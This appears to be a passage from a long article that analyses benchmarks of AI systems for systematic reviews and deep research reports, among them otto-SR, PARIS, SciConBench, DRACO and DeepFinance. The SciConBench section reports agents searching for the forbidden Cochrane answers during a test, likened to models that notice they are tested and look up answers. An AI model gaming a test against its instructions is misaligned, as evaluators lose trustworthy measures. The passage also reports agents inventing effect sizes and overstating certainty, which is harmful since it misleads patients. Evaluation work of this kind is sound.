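Six months after otto-SR appeared, *Human researchers are superior to large language models* (Sollini, Pini and colleagues, 2025, in *Scientific Reports*) came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek, Le Chat and Grok to carry out a systematic review, from the literature search to the finished paper, of a treatment for advanced prostate cancer in which a drug carries a radioactive atom to the tumour. The best of the six found 13 of the 18 papers that belonged in the review, and people wrote the better review.

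Finding 13 of 18 papers is a recall of 72%, but with so few papers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The human reviewers' list also defined which papers belonged, so by this measure they could not have missed any. The result is therefore good evidence that a 2025 chatbot could not be trusted to find everything on a narrow medical topic, but weaker evidence about how often a human team would have missed papers.

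The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they tested different kinds of system on different jobs. otto-SR is a purpose-built pipeline in which software gives a model each record in turn, along with the review's criteria, and stores the decision. If there are 32,357 records, the model makes 32,357 separate judgements, and none is missed because the model stopped early or ran out of space. With a general chatbot, the user asks for a review and the model decides what to search for, how many results to open and when to stop, with nothing requiring it to consider every record.

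The chatbots also had to find the papers, whereas otto-SR received a list that already contained them. The recall of a whole review is the product of both stages:

$$\text{recall} = \text{recall of the search} \times \text{recall of the screening}$$

Cruz and colleagues cite TrialMind, a medical system whose searches found between 71% and 83% of the studies in 100 published reviews. If a search finds 83% of the relevant studies and otto-SR keeps 96.7% of those, the review ends up with about 80%. That is much closer to the best chatbot's 72% than otto-SR's 96.7% is.

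### How 98% accuracy can mean finding nothing

Screening results need careful reading because relevant records are usually rare. Suppose a search returns 1,000 records, 20 of them relevant. System A rejects everything. System B finds 19 of the 20 but also keeps 50 irrelevant records. The last column weights each missed study ten times as heavily as an irrelevant record that somebody has to read.

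| | Relevant records found | Irrelevant records kept | Accuracy | Recall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 of 20 | 0 | 98.0% | 0% | 200 |
| System B | 19 of 20 | 50 | 94.9% | 95% | 60 |

System A is useless, but it has the higher accuracy and a specificity of 100% because it classifies all 980 irrelevant records correctly.

*LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) reanalysed a published comparison of 18 language models on three reviews. In one review, with 172 relevant papers among about 4,500, a small Google model had the highest accuracy of the four models shown, 96.17%, but found none of the relevant papers. Across all three reviews, 46 of the 54 results missed more than half of the relevant papers.

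Madeyski and colleagues recommend reporting "lost evidence", the share of relevant papers that a system rejects, and ranking systems by a measure that weights a missed study more heavily than a false alarm. The choice of measure can change which system ranks first. In one set of 9,695 software engineering articles, the model with the highest accuracy lost 63.3% of the relevant papers, while the model that scored best on the weighted measure lost 5.8%. The right weight depends on the job, and they suggest ten as a cautious default. Readers can apply their own weight if they know how many relevant and irrelevant records a system kept and rejected, but only 7 of the 29 studies that Madeyski and colleagues checked gave all four numbers.

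otto-SR's result holds up well by this standard, since its lead is in sensitivity, the measure that matters most here.

### One review through all its stages

Three projects from autumn 2026 follow reviews through several stages, where earlier tests usually examined one at a time.

Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *SciLitBench*, built a test from their own review of how researchers automate reviews. Their search returned 42,981 records, and 888 papers remained at the end. They tried 22 models whose weights anyone can download, and ranked them at screening by $F_2$, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight:

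$$F_2 = \frac{5 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{4 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Spelling out in the prompt what to include and exclude raised the average $F_2$ on titles and abstracts by 28.8%. Zabaleta and Lin then combined several models' votes and reached 100% recall on a sample that people had already labelled. When they applied this combination to the other 40,981 records, it left 4,165 for people to read, about 90% fewer.

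That 100% comes from a sample with no more than 52 relevant records. To see what the models had missed elsewhere, Zabaleta and Lin checked 500 of the 36,816 rejected records and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.4%, which they describe as low. Even at that rate, the models would have missed about 147 relevant papers. They found 1,767 in the same pool, so their actual recall was probably nearer 92%. Because the sample contained only two misses, recall could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 99%.

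Screening the full texts looked easier still, with the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, reaching 100% recall and an $F_2$ of 0.981. But a program that accepted every paper would have had an $F_2$ of about 0.968, because 172 of the 200 papers in the labelled set were relevant.

Extraction was much worse, though the best models gave the right publication year 97% of the time. The best model's labels for a paper's computational approach overlapped with the human labels by only 37%. No model recovered more than 30% of the evaluation results that people had recorded, or more than 25% of the limitations. The models with the highest precision scored well on it because they reported very little.

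Zabaleta and Lin also used Llama 3.3 70B to run 1,000 papers through all the stages. The model kept 97.6% of the relevant records at the first stage. Of the 33 papers that reached extraction, only four had every field right.

These results fit otto-SR's high score for extraction if its 4,495 data points were mostly definite facts, such as the number of patients in a trial. A paper's limitations are less definite, and two careful people might well list different ones. Zabaleta and Lin had people repeat their own labels after 8 to 12 weeks but did not measure how well different people agreed on the extraction, so there is no human score to compare with the 25%. The models are also much weaker than today's best.

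Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used newer models in *ReviewPilot*, a system with separate agents for searching, screening and extraction. It gives a reason for each screening decision and links extracted values to passages in the papers. They tested it on 5,614 records from epidemiological reviews at Imperial College London, of which 854 were relevant. ReviewPilot scored highest with all three models on their main measure, macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for included and excluded records.

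The number of studies each method missed follows from the other figures they report. With OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, the results were approximately these:

| | Macro F1 | Relevant studies missed | Irrelevant records kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simple prompt | 0.696 | 77 | 1,210 |
| AgentSLR, an earlier system | 0.713 | 89 | 1,093 |
| ReviewPilot | 0.766 | 97 | 781 |

ReviewPilot had the best score because it rejected more irrelevant records, but it also missed the most studies, 11% of the total. If missing a study counts ten times as much as reading an extra record, ReviewPilot still does better, with a weighted error total of 1,751 against 1,980 for the simple prompt. Above a weight of about 21, the simple prompt does better. Xue and colleagues warn that macro scores don't show missed studies separately, and that they refined ReviewPilot on the same records they tested it on. At 23 cents per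 1,000 records, though, a reviewer could easily afford to run several methods and read every record that any of them kept.

PARIS, the system by Cruz and colleagues, covers more of the review process than the others. A lead agent directs 15 other agents to turn a one-sentence question into a finished manuscript, stopping three times for a researcher's decision. The team ran it twice and then audited all the files it had produced.

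In the run with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reviewed AI tools for systematic reviews, the search agent captured only the first five or six results for most of its queries. It stored one-sentence paraphrases instead of the abstracts, so the screening agent never saw the abstracts themselves. Different files listed the number of included papers as 114, 117, 125 or 123. An AI reviewer noticed none of these discrepancies and recommended accepting the manuscript with minor revisions.

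The other run, on chatbots and university students' learning, used the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 and went better. Its quotations matched their sources, and its screening files agreed on how many papers were included. Other counts still differed. One agent counted 13 studies of chatbots that predate language models, while two others counted 19. The first search took only the first page of results for each query, and the resulting collection had only one study from before 2023. After a researcher asked for improvements, a second search raised that number to 19. When the system asked the researcher to rule on borderline papers, the researcher told it to decide for itself, and it decided all 72.

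The PARIS team judges that its system fully supports 8 of PRISMA's 27 items and partly supports 11. The eight it doesn't support include risk of bias and the certainty of the evidence, the part of the zinc review that Cochrane's reviewers and their critics disagreed about. Nobody has yet compared PARIS's reviews with human ones. LUMEN, another 2026 system, does pool results statistically, at a median cost of $22.65 per review. Cruz and colleagues report that LUMEN's results agreed in direction with published analyses on 13 outcomes. Agreement on direction is a lenient test, since both sides of the zinc dispute also agreed on the direction.

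Clark expected fully automated reviews to arrive later than automatic updates. In one sense they already exist, because software can now produce a complete manuscript from a single question. Both runs of PARIS show why such a manuscript can still be based on an incomplete search.

### Cochrane's position on AI

Cochrane supports using AI to help people write its reviews, as long as the reviews stay rigorous, transparent and replicable. Since 2016 it has used machine learning to identify randomised trials, and it is now investing in generative AI. It also warns that many current AI tools don't meet those principles and could lead to a surge of unreliable and biased reviews.

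In 2025 Cochrane issued a joint position statement with JBI, the Campbell Collaboration and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Cruz and colleagues cite it to argue that an automated system should leave its intermediate decisions open to inspection and that people should remain accountable for the important ones. However high its sensitivity, otto-SR working alone would not meet Cochrane's rule that two people judge each study. Neither would PARIS when the researcher using it lets it decide on the borderline papers.

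## Writing a review's conclusion from the open web

otto-SR beat pairs of researchers at screening and extraction, but its users supplied the records and it did not write a conclusion. A test called SciConBench covers the other end of the job. An agent gets only the question behind a Cochrane review, searches the web itself and writes a one-paragraph conclusion. A language model then compares that paragraph with what the Cochrane reviewers wrote.

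In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), a team led from Princeton University, tested eight systems on their benchmark, SciConBench. The best scored 0.337 out of 1 when it could not open the review itself. A newer model has since scored 0.411. No independent experts have taken the test, so these low scores don't establish that AI is far worse than experts at this task.

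### From a review to a list of facts

Every Cochrane review states its objectives in a sentence or two, and GPT-5 turns them into a question. For example, the objective of assessing the benefits and risks of drug treatment before fibroid surgery becomes a question about what those benefits and risks are for women having the surgery. Two medical students checked 100 questions and judged 92% faithful to the objectives and 96% clear and answerable. In one of the failures, from a review of stem cell injections for arthritic knees, GPT-5 made the reviewers' aim of keeping their evidence up to date part of the question.

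The test started with about 9,100 questions and adds new reviews every month. Princeton's *SciConBench*, a public dashboard, tracks results for new models on a fixed set of reviews and on the most recent ones.

To score a paragraph, the team splits it into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information and make sense on their own. GPT-5.1 breaks up each sentence and replaces vague references such as "this treatment" with names. A smaller model restores missing conditions and comparisons, discards irrelevant statements from the AI's paragraph and removes duplicates. Two doctors checked 469 facts and found that 96% faithfully reflected the original sentence. Some of the others overstated it, for example by turning a finding from "some studies" into a general one.

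The next step is to label the facts. A doctor needs about six minutes per fact, so the team uses GPT-5.4 mini as an LLM judge. For precision, the judge compares each fact in the AI's paragraph with the review's abstract and plain-language summary, and labels it supported, contradicted or not supported. For recall, it checks whether the AI's paragraph contains each fact from the reviewers' conclusion. If $S$, $C$ and $N$ are the numbers of supported, contradicted and unsupported facts, the basic formulas are

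$$\text{precision} = \frac{S}{S + C + N}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{reviewers' facts that the AI covered}}{\text{all the reviewers' facts}}$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Jung and colleagues reduce precision more for a contradicted fact than for an unsupported one.

Suppose the reviewers' conclusion on zinc contains four facts: zinc may do little or nothing to prevent colds, it may shorten a cold that has started, it may increase minor side effects, and the evidence that it shortens colds is of low certainty. A hypothetical agent answers with the five facts below.

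| Fact in the agent's answer | Label |
|---|---|
| Zinc may shorten a cold that has started | Supported |
| Zinc may cause minor side effects such as an upset stomach | Supported |
| Taking zinc every day prevents colds | Contradicted |
| Lozenges work best within 24 hours of the first symptoms | Not supported |
| Zinc acetate works better than zinc gluconate | Not supported |

Two of the answer's five facts are supported, so precision is 0.40 before the penalty. The answer covers two of the reviewers' four facts, so recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.44. If the penalty were to count the contradicted fact twice in the denominator, for example, precision would fall to 0.33 and F1 to 0.40.

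This mediocre answer scores about as well as the best model does on average. The two unsupported facts might be true, since the label only means that the review's summary doesn't contain them, so the scoring doesn't distinguish useful extra details from invented ones. A review can also be slightly out of date. Cochrane's review of a therapy for insomnia in people with cancer was published at the end of October 2025 but relied on searches from April. An agent could find a newer trial, describe it correctly and get no credit.

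### Keeping the answer out of reach

A published answer can leak into a test if a model learned it in training or an agent finds it online during the test. To rule out leakage from training, Jung and colleagues used only the 268 reviews that Cochrane had published after the end of January 2025, the latest training cutoff among the eight systems.

To prevent the second, they built a clean-room test. The agents could search Google, search a database of papers and read web pages, but a filter first removed the target review and other pages that would reveal its conclusion. The paper search returned only work published before the review.

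In the team's validation, the filter blocked every copy of the target reviews and 97% of everything it should have blocked. About 7% of the material it removed was harmless (12% for web pages), so the agents also lost a little legitimate evidence. A news story that paraphrased a review without naming it could still get through. Perplexity's two systems use their own search engine, so the team could only set a date limit and block up to 20 addresses per question for them.

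The instructions prohibited the use of Cochrane reviews, but Jung found in the logs that many agents looked for them anyway. Jung compares this to a report from Anthropic about models that recognised they were being tested and searched for the answers. For the systems that regularly used Google, 50% to 82% of their Google searches triggered the filter. Those figures overstate how often the agents tried to cheat, because an innocent search about a treatment often brings up the Cochrane review.

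Outside a test, an agent should find the review. If a patient asks about zinc, for example, the best answer is an accurate account of Cochrane's conclusion. The open-web score is therefore closer to what a user would get when a good review exists, although the instruction to avoid Cochrane complicates this. The clean-room score is closer to what a user would get when no one has written a review, which is when synthesis is most valuable.

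### Scores on the 268 reviews

The table gives average F1 for each system with no tools, with the open web and in the clean room. A dash means the team did not test the system without tools.

| | No tools | Open web | Clean room |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| OpenAI o4-mini-deep-research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
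| Perplexity sonar-deep-research (100 reviews) | – | 0.351 | 0.237 |
| Perplexity sonar-reasoning-pro | – | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
| DR Tulu | – | 0.175 | 0.145 |

Every system did worse in the clean room, and the best one lost a third of its score. Some of that loss may come from harmless pages the filter removed, but it removed so few that they probably don't explain most of the loss.

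More surprisingly, the first column shows that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro scored higher from memory than with clean-room web access, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained almost nothing from searching. Searching also made little difference for four newer models with downloadable weights, whose clean-room scores were within 0.022 of their scores from memory. On this measure, searching and reading widely added very little to these models' performance, even though it is supposed to be an agent's main advantage over a person.

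Nearly 90% of the reviews were about treatments, and every system except DR Tulu did worse on those than on the rest. The writer of a treatment review has to combine estimates from several trials, as in the zinc review.

### Newer models

In September 2026 the team tested seven newer models in the clean room, on 185 reviews published between July 2025 and September 2026. These are six of them:

| | F1 | Recall | Precision |
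|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.411 | 0.450 | 0.440 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.324 | 0.463 | 0.284 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.323 | 0.402 | 0.329 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.321 | 0.430 | 0.295 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (180 reviews) | 0.312 | 0.481 | 0.264 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.299 | 0.372 | 0.300 |

The seventh model had a precision of 0.294, a recall of 0.439 and an F1 of 0.319. No model exceeded 0.49 on any measure. (Average F1 is lower than the other two columns suggest because the team calculates it for each paragraph before averaging, so a paragraph that does badly on either measure gets a low score.)

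GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 and o3-deep-research scored 0.337, but on different sets of reviews. The sets seem about equally hard, since Kimi K3 scored 0.308 on 100 of the original reviews and 0.323 on the newer ones. GPT-6.1 Sol's higher score is therefore probably a real improvement. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon came out too late for this round.

GPT-6.1 Sol leads because of its precision. Claude Opus 5.5 covered more of the reviewers' facts than any other model but came sixth because it had the lowest precision. A researcher who wants a checklist of possible findings might well prefer Opus.

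Longer answers tend to have higher recall and lower precision. The reviewers' conclusions contain about 10 facts on average, while GPT-5.1's paragraphs in the clean room contained 53 and o3-deep-research's contained 30. Agents were also told to cover the strengths and limitations of the evidence, its gaps and the research that would fill them, so a thorough answer may include many reasonable statements that would not fit in a short abstract.

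Length also explains much of the contradiction rate in the clean room, where 73% of o3-deep-research's conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the Cochrane review. Only 6.3% of its individual facts did so, but at 30 facts per paragraph, that averages nearly two contradictions per conclusion. DR Tulu had the lowest rate of conclusions with a contradiction, 45%, despite also having the lowest F1. It wrote about half as many facts per paragraph, so it had fewer chances to contradict the review.

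### Where the answers went wrong

Jung and colleagues read 30 conclusions closely and found three common faults: wrong directions of effect, misjudged certainty and too little detail. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, misjudged certainty when it wrote that high-quality evidence showed that the DASH diet, which doctors recommend for high blood pressure, was a powerful way to prevent heart disease. Cochrane's reviewers had called the diet's effect on heart attacks, strokes and deaths inconclusive, with evidence of low or very low certainty. A patient who trusted Gemini's answer might expect far more from the diet than the evidence justifies.

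The team's example of a wrong direction is less clear. The agent, o3-deep-research, wrote that large trials of early open surgery for one kind of bleeding in the brain had found no significant improvement in survival or recovery. Cochrane's reviewers concluded that surgery to remove the clot may improve both. Both statements could be true, because the agent was describing one type of operation and the reviewers were describing clot-removal surgery in general. The agent's answer would still mislead a reader who wanted to know whether surgery helps.

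The team also checked 20 randomly chosen logs to see where the agents failed. It found synthesis failures in 18 of them and failures to find or choose the right sources in 6, so at least four logs had both. Agents turned "very uncertain" evidence into claims that a treatment works, sometimes after retrieving the Cochrane review that contradicted them. They also reported precise effect sizes that appeared in none of their sources. The source failures included choosing older studies over newer and better ones, and using studies outside the scope of the question.

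This suggests that weighing evidence is a bigger problem than finding it. But invented numbers are easy to spot in a log, and trials that never came up in any search don't appear there at all, so six in 20 is probably an underestimate of the failures to find evidence.

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tested models without requiring them to search. It turned the conclusions of 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions with a fixed set of answers, and gave 25 models the studies behind each question. Even the best model failed to match the reviewers at least 37% of the time. The models tended to treat weak studies as more reliable than they were, which fits the overstated certainty in the SciConBench logs. All 25 models are now old, but the result shows that a perfect search would not have been enough for them to match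 the reviewers.

### Tools already in use

Jung and colleagues gave the same 268 questions to three products that the public or doctors already use. Google AI Overview is the summary above Google's search results, AI Mode is Google's chat-style search, and OpenEvidence is a medical assistant for clinicians. None of them worked under clean-room conditions. The prompt asked for the best and most recent evidence and didn't rule out Cochrane, so the products were free to find the review and use it.

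| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Conclusions with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 0.580 | 0.541 | 0.522 | 50.8% |
| Google AI Overview | 0.508 | 0.367 | 0.384 | 56.3% |
| Google AI Mode | 0.443 | 0.380 | 0.361 | 59.0% |

OpenEvidence did best, but it left out nearly half of the reviewers' facts. About 3% of the facts it stated contradicted the review. Its F1 is close to the 0.508 that o3-deep-research scored on the open web, so the tools Princeton's team gave the agents probably didn't cause the low scores on SciConBench.

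These products have access to the answer and still miss much of it, which is a stronger criticism than a low clean-room score. However, the questions were more formal than most people's, and the prompt asked for a single paragraph about the strengths and limits of the evidence. Someone who types "does zinc help a cold" into Google will get a different kind of answer, whose accuracy this audit doesn't measure.

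### What a second team of experts would score

To find out how high a score could go, Jung and colleagues submitted the reviewers' own conclusions from 100 of the reviews as if an AI had written them. These scored 0.95, which shows that the scoring method gives a perfect answer a high score. They point out that this is not a human score, because it compares the answer key with itself. They decided against recruiting experts to write fresh conclusions because a Cochrane review can take more than two years.

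An independent team would lose marks just for using different words, because the judge is strict about wording and sometimes misses that two medical terms mean nearly the same thing. In one case, both doctors accepted a statement about antibiotics for acute rhinosinusitis, an inflammation of the nose and sinuses, but the judge rejected it because the review discussed colds and rhinitis.

The team's own validation figures give the size of this effect on recall. The doctors had marked 45 of 113 facts as covered, and the judge accepted 36 of those and wrongly accepted 2 others. At these rates, a second team that actually covered 80% of the reviewers' facts would get credit for about 65%. The same strictness lowers AI systems' scores, so GPT-6.1 Sol's recall of 0.45 might correspond to a true figure of about 0.55.

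The doctors also disagreed with each other, giving the same label to only 69% of the facts in the precision task and 83% in the recall task. A third doctor settled the rest. In one case, the reviewers had concluded that extra rehabilitation alongside the usual amount may help people after a stroke, while the AI's paragraph stated that higher doses of therapy generally produce better movement. One doctor thought this covered the reviewers' point, and the other did not. The judge's labels matched individual doctors' labels about as often as the doctors' labels matched each other, so it is a reasonable substitute for one of them. But if trained readers disagree this often about whether two texts mean the same thing, any score depends partly on who does the labelling.

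Two expert teams can also disagree about substance. Hemilä and Chalker had nearly the same zinc trials as Cochrane's reviewers, but they concluded that lozenges shorten adults' colds by 37% and called the evidence very strong. If they submitted that conclusion to SciConBench, the judge would probably count "very strong" as a contradiction and the 37% as unsupported. They would also get no credit for the facts about prevention and side effects unless they added those facts. Their score could easily be below GPT-6.1 Sol's. However, they wrote as critics of the review, and a team answering the same question afresh would usually agree with Cochrane more than they did.

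A second Cochrane team would therefore probably score well below 0.95 but still above 0.411. The agents' worst mistakes, such as inventing an effect size or calling very uncertain evidence strong, go beyond differences of wording or emphasis, and a careful team should rarely make them. Until somebody tests such a team, we can only guess how far above 0.411 it would score.

The comparison also gives the two sides very different amounts of time and money. In the clean room, o3-deep-research made about 15 tool calls per question and spent 78 cents, while a Cochrane team may have worked for more than a year. A single doctor with an hour and the same search tools would be a closer match, and might also fall far short of 0.95. SciConBench shows that AI conclusions differ a great deal from a Cochrane team's, often in ways that could affect a patient's decision, but not whether that doctor would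 do any better.

Existing reviews might supply part of the missing comparison. Cochrane's reviewers noted that other teams had already published analyses of the insomnia therapy for people with cancer. Where another team has answered the same question at about the same time, the judge could score that team's conclusion against Cochrane's, as it does an agent's.

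## Rubric scores for long reports, and whether the graders are reliable

SciConBench can score a conclusion by comparing it with one Cochrane has already written. For most questions people give a deep research agent, no such text exists, so testers write a rubric instead, and a grader marks each criterion as met or not met. The resulting percentage can show how close AI is to a professional only if somebody also scores professionals on the same rubric. Graders also make mistakes, whether they are language models or experts.

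### How DRACO turns requirements into a percentage

*DRACO* (2026) is a test from the search company Perplexity, with 100 tasks in ten areas, including finance, law and medicine. The team started from 1,000 requests users had sent to Perplexity's research agent in autumn 2025, choosing ones where the user had reacted badly to an answer. A language model removed personal details and made the requests more specific, for example by adding a time span or more countries to compare.

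Twenty-six specialists, including doctors, lawyers and financial analysts, worked on the rubrics. Each rubric went through four steps:

1. One expert drafted it with a language model's help, usually in 45 to 60 minutes.
2. A second expert reviewed the draft and proposed changes.
3. Perplexity's agent attempted the task. If it scored above 90%, the first expert had to revise the rubric, which happened with about 45% of the tasks.
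4. A third expert and an AI specialist made a final check and sent back about 10%.

The average rubric has 39.3 criteria. About half of them (20.5) concern facts, 8.6 the breadth and depth of the analysis, 5.6 the presentation and 4.8 the citations. Each criterion has a weight, and about a tenth have negative weights because they describe faults. An LLM judge decides whether the report meets each one. If $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 when the report meets it and 0 otherwise, then

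$$\text{score} = \max\left(0,\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{\sum_i m_i w_i}{\sum_i \max(0, w_i)}\right)\right)$$

The denominator is the most points a report could earn. Here is an invented rubric for two reports on zinc that differ in a single sentence:

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that zinc may shorten a cold by about two days | +20 | Met | Met |
| States that the evidence is of low certainty | +10 | Not met | Not met |
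| Mentions minor side effects | +10 | Met | Met |
| Cites the original trials | +10 | Met | Met |
| Advises taking zinc instead of seeing a doctor about a high fever | −50 | Not met | Met |
| **Score** | | **80%** | **0%** |

Report B earns 40 points and loses 50, so it gets the minimum score of zero. DRACO's experts do give harmful medical guidance a weight of −50, and the most dangerous advice −500. If every criterion counted equally, Report B would score 60%. The score therefore depends heavily on the experts' judgment of how much each criterion matters.

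Perplexity's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored highest in the original results, at 70.5%. Google's agent scored 59.0% and OpenAI's o3 agent 52.1%. Perplexity was testing its own product on its own benchmark, though the third step had made the rubrics harder for that product specifically.

The winning agent scored 90.3% for presentation but only 67.9% for factual accuracy. Despite its name, the factual score is closer to recall than to precision, because nearly all its criteria give credit for stating a particular fact. A report that omits the fact loses as many points as one that gets it wrong.

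### What a score of 0.5 means on DeepResearch Bench

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, took a different approach. Experienced specialists wrote 100 research tasks in 22 fields, half in Chinese and half in English. For each task, an LLM judge chooses the criteria and their weights, then marks the agent's report alongside a reference report. The team added the reference because judges who saw one report at a time tended to give everything high marks. If $S$ is a report's weighted mark, its final score is

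$$\text{score} = \frac{S_{\text{report}}}{S_{\text{report}} + S_{\text{reference}}}$$

A report as good as the reference scores 0.5. The formula squeezes scores together, so small differences in score reflect larger differences in the underlying marks. If the reference gets 8 out of 10, a perfect report scores 0.56 and one that gets 4 scores 0.33.

Du and colleagues took the reference reports from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research in April 2025, although *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as "expert reference reports". An agent that scores above 0.5 has therefore beaten an AI report that is now more than a year and a half old, not an expert's.

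The choice of references also explains the first set of results. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research came first with 0.489, just under parity, because the judge compared it with other reports by the same product. OpenAI's agent scored 0.470, so its marks were about 89% as high as the reference's.

Du and colleagues also checked whether the cited pages supported the reports' statements. They did for 81% of citations from Google's agent and 90% from Perplexity's, but Google's agent averaged 111 supported citations per report, compared with 31 for Perplexity's. These figures imply roughly 25 unsupported citations in a typical Google report and three or four in a Perplexity one.

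Other testers use human-written texts as their standard. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) criticises reference texts written by models and instead uses Wikipedia's "Good Articles", which have passed a review. DeepResearch Bench II has 9,430 criteria drawn from expert-written articles, and experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing them, according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026). These are better standards, but they don't provide a human score either. An article will meet nearly all the criteria drawn from it, just as Cochrane's own conclusions scored 0.95 on SciConBench, but a second expert's article on the same topic might score much lower.

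### Company deals and Wikipedia trees

*DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on work from private equity and investment banking. Each of the 21 tasks comes with a "data room", a folder of about 19 files such as contracts, accounts, emails and meeting notes, some of which conflict. A task takes a professional 27.1 hours on average. In one example, a seller wants $50.5 million when the deal completes and another $3 million later if two products go into production. The model has to work out what the company is worth and what to offer. The reference answer is $50.803 million in cash, with no later payment.

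Finance professionals wrote an average of 84 criteria per task. These cover the result, whether the model found and used the relevant evidence, and whether that evidence supports the model's assumptions. A model can therefore earn credit for sound steps even if its final number is wrong.

GPT-6 Astra met 57.6% of the criteria, the highest score among 22 model configurations. The 95% confidence interval runs from 49.5% to 66.2%, so GPT-6 Astra isn't clearly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (54.8%), Claude Sonnet 5.5 (54.6%) or GPT-6.1 Sol (54.3%). GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.17 per task, compared with $6.73 for GPT-6 Astra.

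The models usually calculated correctly, but often from the wrong inputs. In a lending task, they worked out how much a company could borrow from the wrong earnings figure. In a task about drug royalties, they applied the payment rules correctly to a forecast that left out a sales channel. They also found decisive evidence without acting on it. In one acquisition, a different closing date would have cut the required offer by $1.25 million. In several attempts, leading models noted that the buyer could choose the date, but they didn't find the saving in any of them.

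These are failures of synthesis in the strict sense, since the model had the relevant facts and didn't combine them. But the percentage doesn't show how many such failures there were, because one error can make the model fail many criteria. A wrong earnings figure, for example, changes the valuation, the loan and the investors' returns.

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) scores reports separately for breadth and depth. Its software starts from a Wikipedia article and follows links up to three steps to build a tree of related topics. Claude Opus 4.8 then selects ten main branches, writes a research question about them, and turns every link into a criterion. The 144 questions have 44,102 criteria, or about 306 each. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judges the reports, so the scores are not expert ratings. In a check against human labels, the judge had a macro F1 of 0.893.

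Breadth is how much of the main branches a report covers, with each branch counting equally. Depth is how far the report follows chains of linked facts within branches.

| | Breadth | Depth | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.1% | 61.9% | 57.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 49.1% | 53.7% | 51.0% |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 45.8% | 54.3% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.1% | 54.0% | 47.8% |

All 16 agents scored higher for depth than for breadth, which seems to contradict the idea that breadth is AI's strong point. At least part of the gap comes from the formulas, because the depth score gives more weight to the branches a report covers best and the breadth score does not. The differences between agents are more informative. o3 Deep Research beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.7 points on breadth but only 0.3 on depth.

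The reports also have to match a list that the agents never see, and an excellent report could choose different facts from the 306 that happened to come from Wikipedia's links. Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.5% with ordinary web search and 47.9% when it could search only Wikipedia, probably in part because the criteria came from there.

### No human scores

None of these tests scored a person on the rubric:

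| | Source of the criteria | AI systems scored | People scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRACO, original results | Experts with AI help | 7 | 0 |
| DeepResearch Bench, original results | An LLM judge | 16 | 0 |
| DeepFinance | Finance professionals | 22 | 0 |
| DRBench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8, from Wikipedia | 16 | 0 |

The same is true of *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 agents on everyday and professional questions and scored them against 4,014 expert-written criteria. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 63.4%.

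DeepFinance has no human baseline, so GPT-6 Astra's 57.6% does not show whether it has reached professional standard. The models are far from that standard if a competent banker would score 95%, but the best ones have reached it if the banker would score 55%. A banker would not have the reference solution that the criteria writers had, and with 27 hours and a folder of conflicting documents might also overlook the closing date. On WideSearch, where the testers did measure human performance, one person working alone got only 20% of the tables entirely right.

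Testers also make tests harder when AI does too well on them. DRACO's experts revised a rubric if Perplexity's agent scored too high, and the LifeSearch team tightened tasks that proved too easy. *FinAutoRubric* (2026), a test based on financial analysts' questions, used GPT-5.6 Sol to write its rubrics under expert guidance. The newer GPT-6 Astra still fell well short of full marks. A low score can therefore result from testers deliberately writing a hard test, and it doesn't show that people would find the test easier.

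Cost only partly explains the gap. Having one professional do each DeepFinance task would take about 570 hours in total, which is expensive, but the LifeSearch team spent more than 4,500 hours building its test.

Even without human scores, rubrics can rank AI systems and identify specific mistakes. For example, overpaying by $1.25 million is a serious error no matter how many bankers would make it.

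### How well LLM judges match people

The same report can get very different scores from different judges. The DRACO team had three models grade the same systems:

| | Gemini 3 Pro as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.5% | 50.4% | 75.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.8% | 42.7% | 70.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 59.0% | 37.8% | 61.4% |
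| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 52.1% | 31.7% | 49.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.7% | 31.9% | 58.7% |

*DRACO* describes the ranking as stable, which is true of the top places, but the order of OpenAI's agent and Claude Opus 4.5 depends on the judge. OpenAI's agent is five points ahead with the first judge and nine points behind with the third. The Claude judge also seems biased towards its own family. It gave the two plain Claude models 10 to 12 points more than the Gemini judge did, while no other system gained more than about five.

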